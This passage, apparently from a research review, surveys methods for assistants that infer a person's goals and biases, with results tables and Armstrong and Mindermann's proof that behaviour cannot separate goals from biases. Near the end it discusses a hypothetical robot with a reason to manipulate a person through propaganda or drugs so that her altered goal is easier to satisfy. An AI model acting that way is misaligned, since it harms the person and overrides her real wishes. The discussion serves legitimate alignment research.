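In the first experiment, simulated people planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half had an "anchoring bias" and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, the assistant's users had better trips than users of any rival method from the 18th interaction onward. The rivals included programs that first learned a person's preferences, by watching her or asking her to compare trips, and then planned the trip for her. Assistants that assumed everyone had the bias, or that no one did, fell significantly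 behind after 11 interactions. When De Peuter and Kaski also let the assistant edit the trip directly, it was ahead of the rivals from the eighth interaction, partly because it could add sights that a biased person wouldn't consider. They point out that the user then can't stop a bad change.

In the second experiment, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make over 50 steps, and most of them over- or underestimated demand. The results come from 20 runs:

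| Who decides | Average total reward |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Program that takes over after watching her | 165.6 |
| Person with advice, assistant assumes she is pessimistic | 173.3 |
| Person with advice, assistant assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Person with advice, assistant assumes she is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Person with advice, assistant infers her bias | 185.5 |
| Program that knows her true reward function | 187.6 |

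Advice based on an inferred bias raised the reward by 61.8, and about 80% of that gain remained when the assistant assumed everyone was a pessimist, so most of the benefit didn't depend on inferring ψ correctly. A poor suggestion does little harm if the person rejects it, but someone whose bias leads her to accept bad advice doesn't have this protection.

According to the appendices to the 2022 version of *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, planning one day trip took about ten hours of processor time, roughly the same as for the assistant that ignored anchoring bias. Inferring whether the user had the bias added little time because the planner always ran 750,000 simulations per suggestion. But it meant the assistant's 1,024 sampled users had to cover more possibilities, when interest or lack of interest in each of twenty topics already allows about a million combinations.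 The assistant still identified whether a person had the bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions.

Every simulated person followed the assistant's model of how people respond to advice, with traits drawn from almost the same priors that the assistant used. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they think a perfect model of a real person is unlikely.

### Suggestions that are hard to check

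A person may also refuse a good suggestion because checking it takes too much effort. A programmer might accept a small patch but reject a sweeping rewrite that would have served her better. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, put the probability that she accepts at

1 / (1 + exp(−κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)])).

ΔV is what the change is worth to her, which depends on θ. The distance d measures how far the proposal is from the current state, and g converts that distance into effort. The two unknown traits in ψ are ρ, how much effort puts her off, and κ, how consistently she responds. If she rejects a proposal, the assistant has to consider that she may not have wanted the change or that it may have taken too much effort to check.

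Zhu and colleagues prove that the proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones the human will probably reject. Her answer to a tiny change hardly depends on ρ, and she rejects a huge one almost regardless of ρ, so the most informative distance lies in between. In their example, ΔV = d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. She is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2, but the assistant learns most at about 3, where she accepts less than a fifth of the time. An assistant that always makes the proposal she is most likely to accept would learn less about ρ.

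The planner looks two proposals ahead and computes how each possible answer would change its belief. In the main test, the belief covered 1,152 combinations of four goals, 36 values of ρ and eight values of κ. With 18 possible proposals and two possible answers at each step, choosing one proposal takes about 18² · 2² · 1,152 ≈ 1.5 million evaluations. If ρ and κ were known, it would take about 5,200.

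In this test, the assistant had five proposals to bring a simulated user to the end of one of four branching paths, without knowing which one she preferred. When checking took a lot of effort, the planners succeeded this often over 200 runs:

| Planner | Reached her preferred goal |
| --- | --- |
| Looks one proposal ahead | 21.5% |
| Looks two ahead and anticipates learning | 51.5% |
| Looks two ahead and ignores future learning | 76.5% |
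| Looks two ahead and knows θ and ψ | 99% |

With less effort, planners that looked only one step ahead did at least as well as the full method.

The full method scored 25 points below the planner that reached 76.5%, which learns from every real answer but plans as if its belief will not change. (QMDP makes the opposite mistake.) Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in this task already produce informative answers, so anticipating them is partly redundant. That would explain a tie better than a gap this large. A planner that looked ahead to the end of the task could not do worse on average across the users its prior describes. The full method looked only two proposals ahead, and the test used a single high value of ρ, so either could be responsible.

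A second task allowed only two proposals. The assistant could propose one of two goals immediately, or first propose a less valuable step that would show which goal the user preferred. The full planner always took the exploratory step and found the right goal 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the planner that ignored future learning. The average value to the user was only slightly higher, at 4.73 rather than 4.54, because the wrong goal was still worth 4 and the right one 5. Here too, the simulated users behaved as the assistant's model assumed.

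### Learning the bias before the goal

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine estimate ψ before the assistant has to help with an unknown goal. They assume that a person who acts badly is acting sensibly given false beliefs about how the world works, and ψ represents those beliefs. An algorithm watches her do tasks whose goals it knows, then finds the beliefs that make her actions most probable if she chose them in a noisily rational way. The assistant keeps this single estimate of ψ when it later helps her with an unknown goal, so its planning problem doesn't grow.

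One known task is not enough to infer what a person believes her actions do. If she is only ever steering towards a single target, the belief that every action leads there would explain anything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and in some experiments they also assume that her beliefs are close to the truth.

Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, the game that Hong and colleagues also used, to test the method. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. The algorithm inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant could then help without knowing where a player wanted to land. It estimated where she expected each thruster command to take her, then chose the command that would actually have that effect.

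With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the algorithm had learned the players' beliefs accurately. But the help also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier whatever a player believed. The study compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so it can't separate the effect of learning players' beliefs from the effect of slowing the lander.

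The method also treats her beliefs as fixed. This assumption suits someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it hard to control, but a beginner's beliefs may change from one attempt to the next.

### A human who is still learning what she wants

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the hidden part of the human changes throughout the task because she is learning which option she likes. The robot therefore needs a belief about both θ and what she has experienced so far. The experiments use four options, each giving a reward of 0 or 1, and last fifty rounds. The robot knows how often it has chosen each option but not how often that option gave a reward of 1. If the rounds divide evenly among the options, more than 33,000 combinations of these reward counts are possible by the end, for every value of θ. To avoid tracking them, the paper uses a neural network with memory, trained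 on simulated people.

One version lets the robot either choose an option itself or leave the choice to her. The trained robot first tries the options so that she can learn what they are like, then lets her choose while it watches, and finally picks the option she seems to prefer. A robot that assumes she already knows what she likes skips the first phase.

These robots have to assume a rule by which she learns. The table shows how much reward they added over fifty rounds, compared with no help, when she had the final say over nothing but her requests:

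| How she really learns | Robot assumes the correct rule | Robot assumes she usually picks the best so far | Robot assumes she learns almost perfectly | Robot assumes she already knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually picks the best so far | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to the chance that each is best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
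| Gives extra weight to options she is unsure about | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the human usually picks the best option so far helped all four imperfect learners, while assuming that she learns almost perfectly hurt three of them. The entry for a perfect learner whom the robot models correctly is negative because training was imperfect, since a robot that simply granted her requests would score 0. A designer could add the learning rule to ψ, but each robot here assumes a single rule and can't detect when that rule is wrong.

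Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extend the model to risk-averse people in settings where rewards are observable. Their robot treats risk aversion as a bias and corrects for it. But a person who simply values safety could make the same choices, and correcting her would be a mistake.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

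The block game has the same problem if the robot doesn't know how often people want each shape. A literal human who wants B in 80% of rounds starts on top in 40% of them, and so does a pedagogic human who wants B in 40%. The robot can't tell them apart, however long it watches. But the best reply to a block at the side is "top" for the literal human and "side" for the pedagogic one. The wrong choice lowers the average reward from 1.6 to 1.2 with the literal human, and from 2 to 0.8 with the pedagogic one.

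*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her biases. The robot knows her policy π perfectly and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Her behaviour rules out no reward function, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The paper also applies an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

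Armstrong and Mindermann's robot doesn't know how the person plans, and the ambiguity it faces remains even if it observes her in every possible situation. The ambiguity in Skalse and Abate's work is milder because their robot knows how the person plans and only has to find the reward.

The usual way out is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that three absurd pairs do very well:

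| Her planner | Her reward function |
| --- | --- |
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for all others |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for all others |

A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for π with one short extra step, applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. A program for each absurd pair is only a few lines longer than a program for π, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible pair also has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of information that π doesn't contain, since people disagree even about which choices are rational, but they leave this step as a conjecture.

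Another part of the result doesn't need the conjecture. If both halves of the true pair are reversed, the new pair describes her as wanting the opposite of what she really wants and planning to get the opposite of what she wants. This produces identical behaviour, and the program is barely longer. The robot therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether to help her or work against her. The result does depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest program, but choosing that language would require knowing the answer.

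A post titled *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* applies this to assistance games. Suppose the robot can start with a manipulative act, such as propaganda or drugs, after which the human pursues a different goal. The robot could conclude that it has damaged her judgement and that her original goal still counts, but her behaviour also fits the explanation that she always wanted one thing if left alone and another if manipulated. If it accepts the second explanation, the robot has a reason to manipulate her whenever the new goal is easier to satisfy. A commenter on the post suggests adding her internal state to the game as a hidden variable. The robot could then represent the manipulation, but it would still need to be told which goal to serve.

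### What the methods add to behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and that a robot needs such assumptions too.

De Peuter and Kaski, and Zhu and colleagues, build their assumptions into the human model. In both models, the person is always more likely to accept a suggestion the more she thinks it is worth to her, which rules out the reversed person. They also restrict ψ to a few traits with known priors. After two interactions, the assistant could tell two permitted kinds of people apart with 95% accuracy. But someone who refused distant sights because she disliked walking would look much like someone with the anchoring bias. The assistive bandit requires even more assumptions, because it fixes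 the learning rule and infers only what the person has experienced and what she likes.

Reddy and colleagues rely mainly on tasks where the person's goal is known. Her behavior rules out a planner that ignores the reward if it differs between two of these tasks, and it rules out the reversed planner if she pursues the known goals at all. In the recordings behind AssistanceZero's human models, the researchers also knew the goal, which was the house each person was building. A planner that is sensible in the known tasks and reversed everywhere else would still fit her behavior, so this approach has to assume that her biases carry over to new tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried inferring rewards and beliefs together, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

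Known goals work less well when the robot is trying to learn whether the human teaches. If the robot asks someone to build shape B ten times, a literal human will start at the side about five times, and a pedagogic human should never do so. But a pedagogic human who knows that the robot already knows the goal has no reason to teach, so she may act like a literal one.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could help where her actions don't reveal her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think he will because he seems confident. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards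 or from the opponent's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. None of the four assistance methods uses such evidence. To get it from a human brain, a researcher would first have to establish what the brain's internal signals represent.
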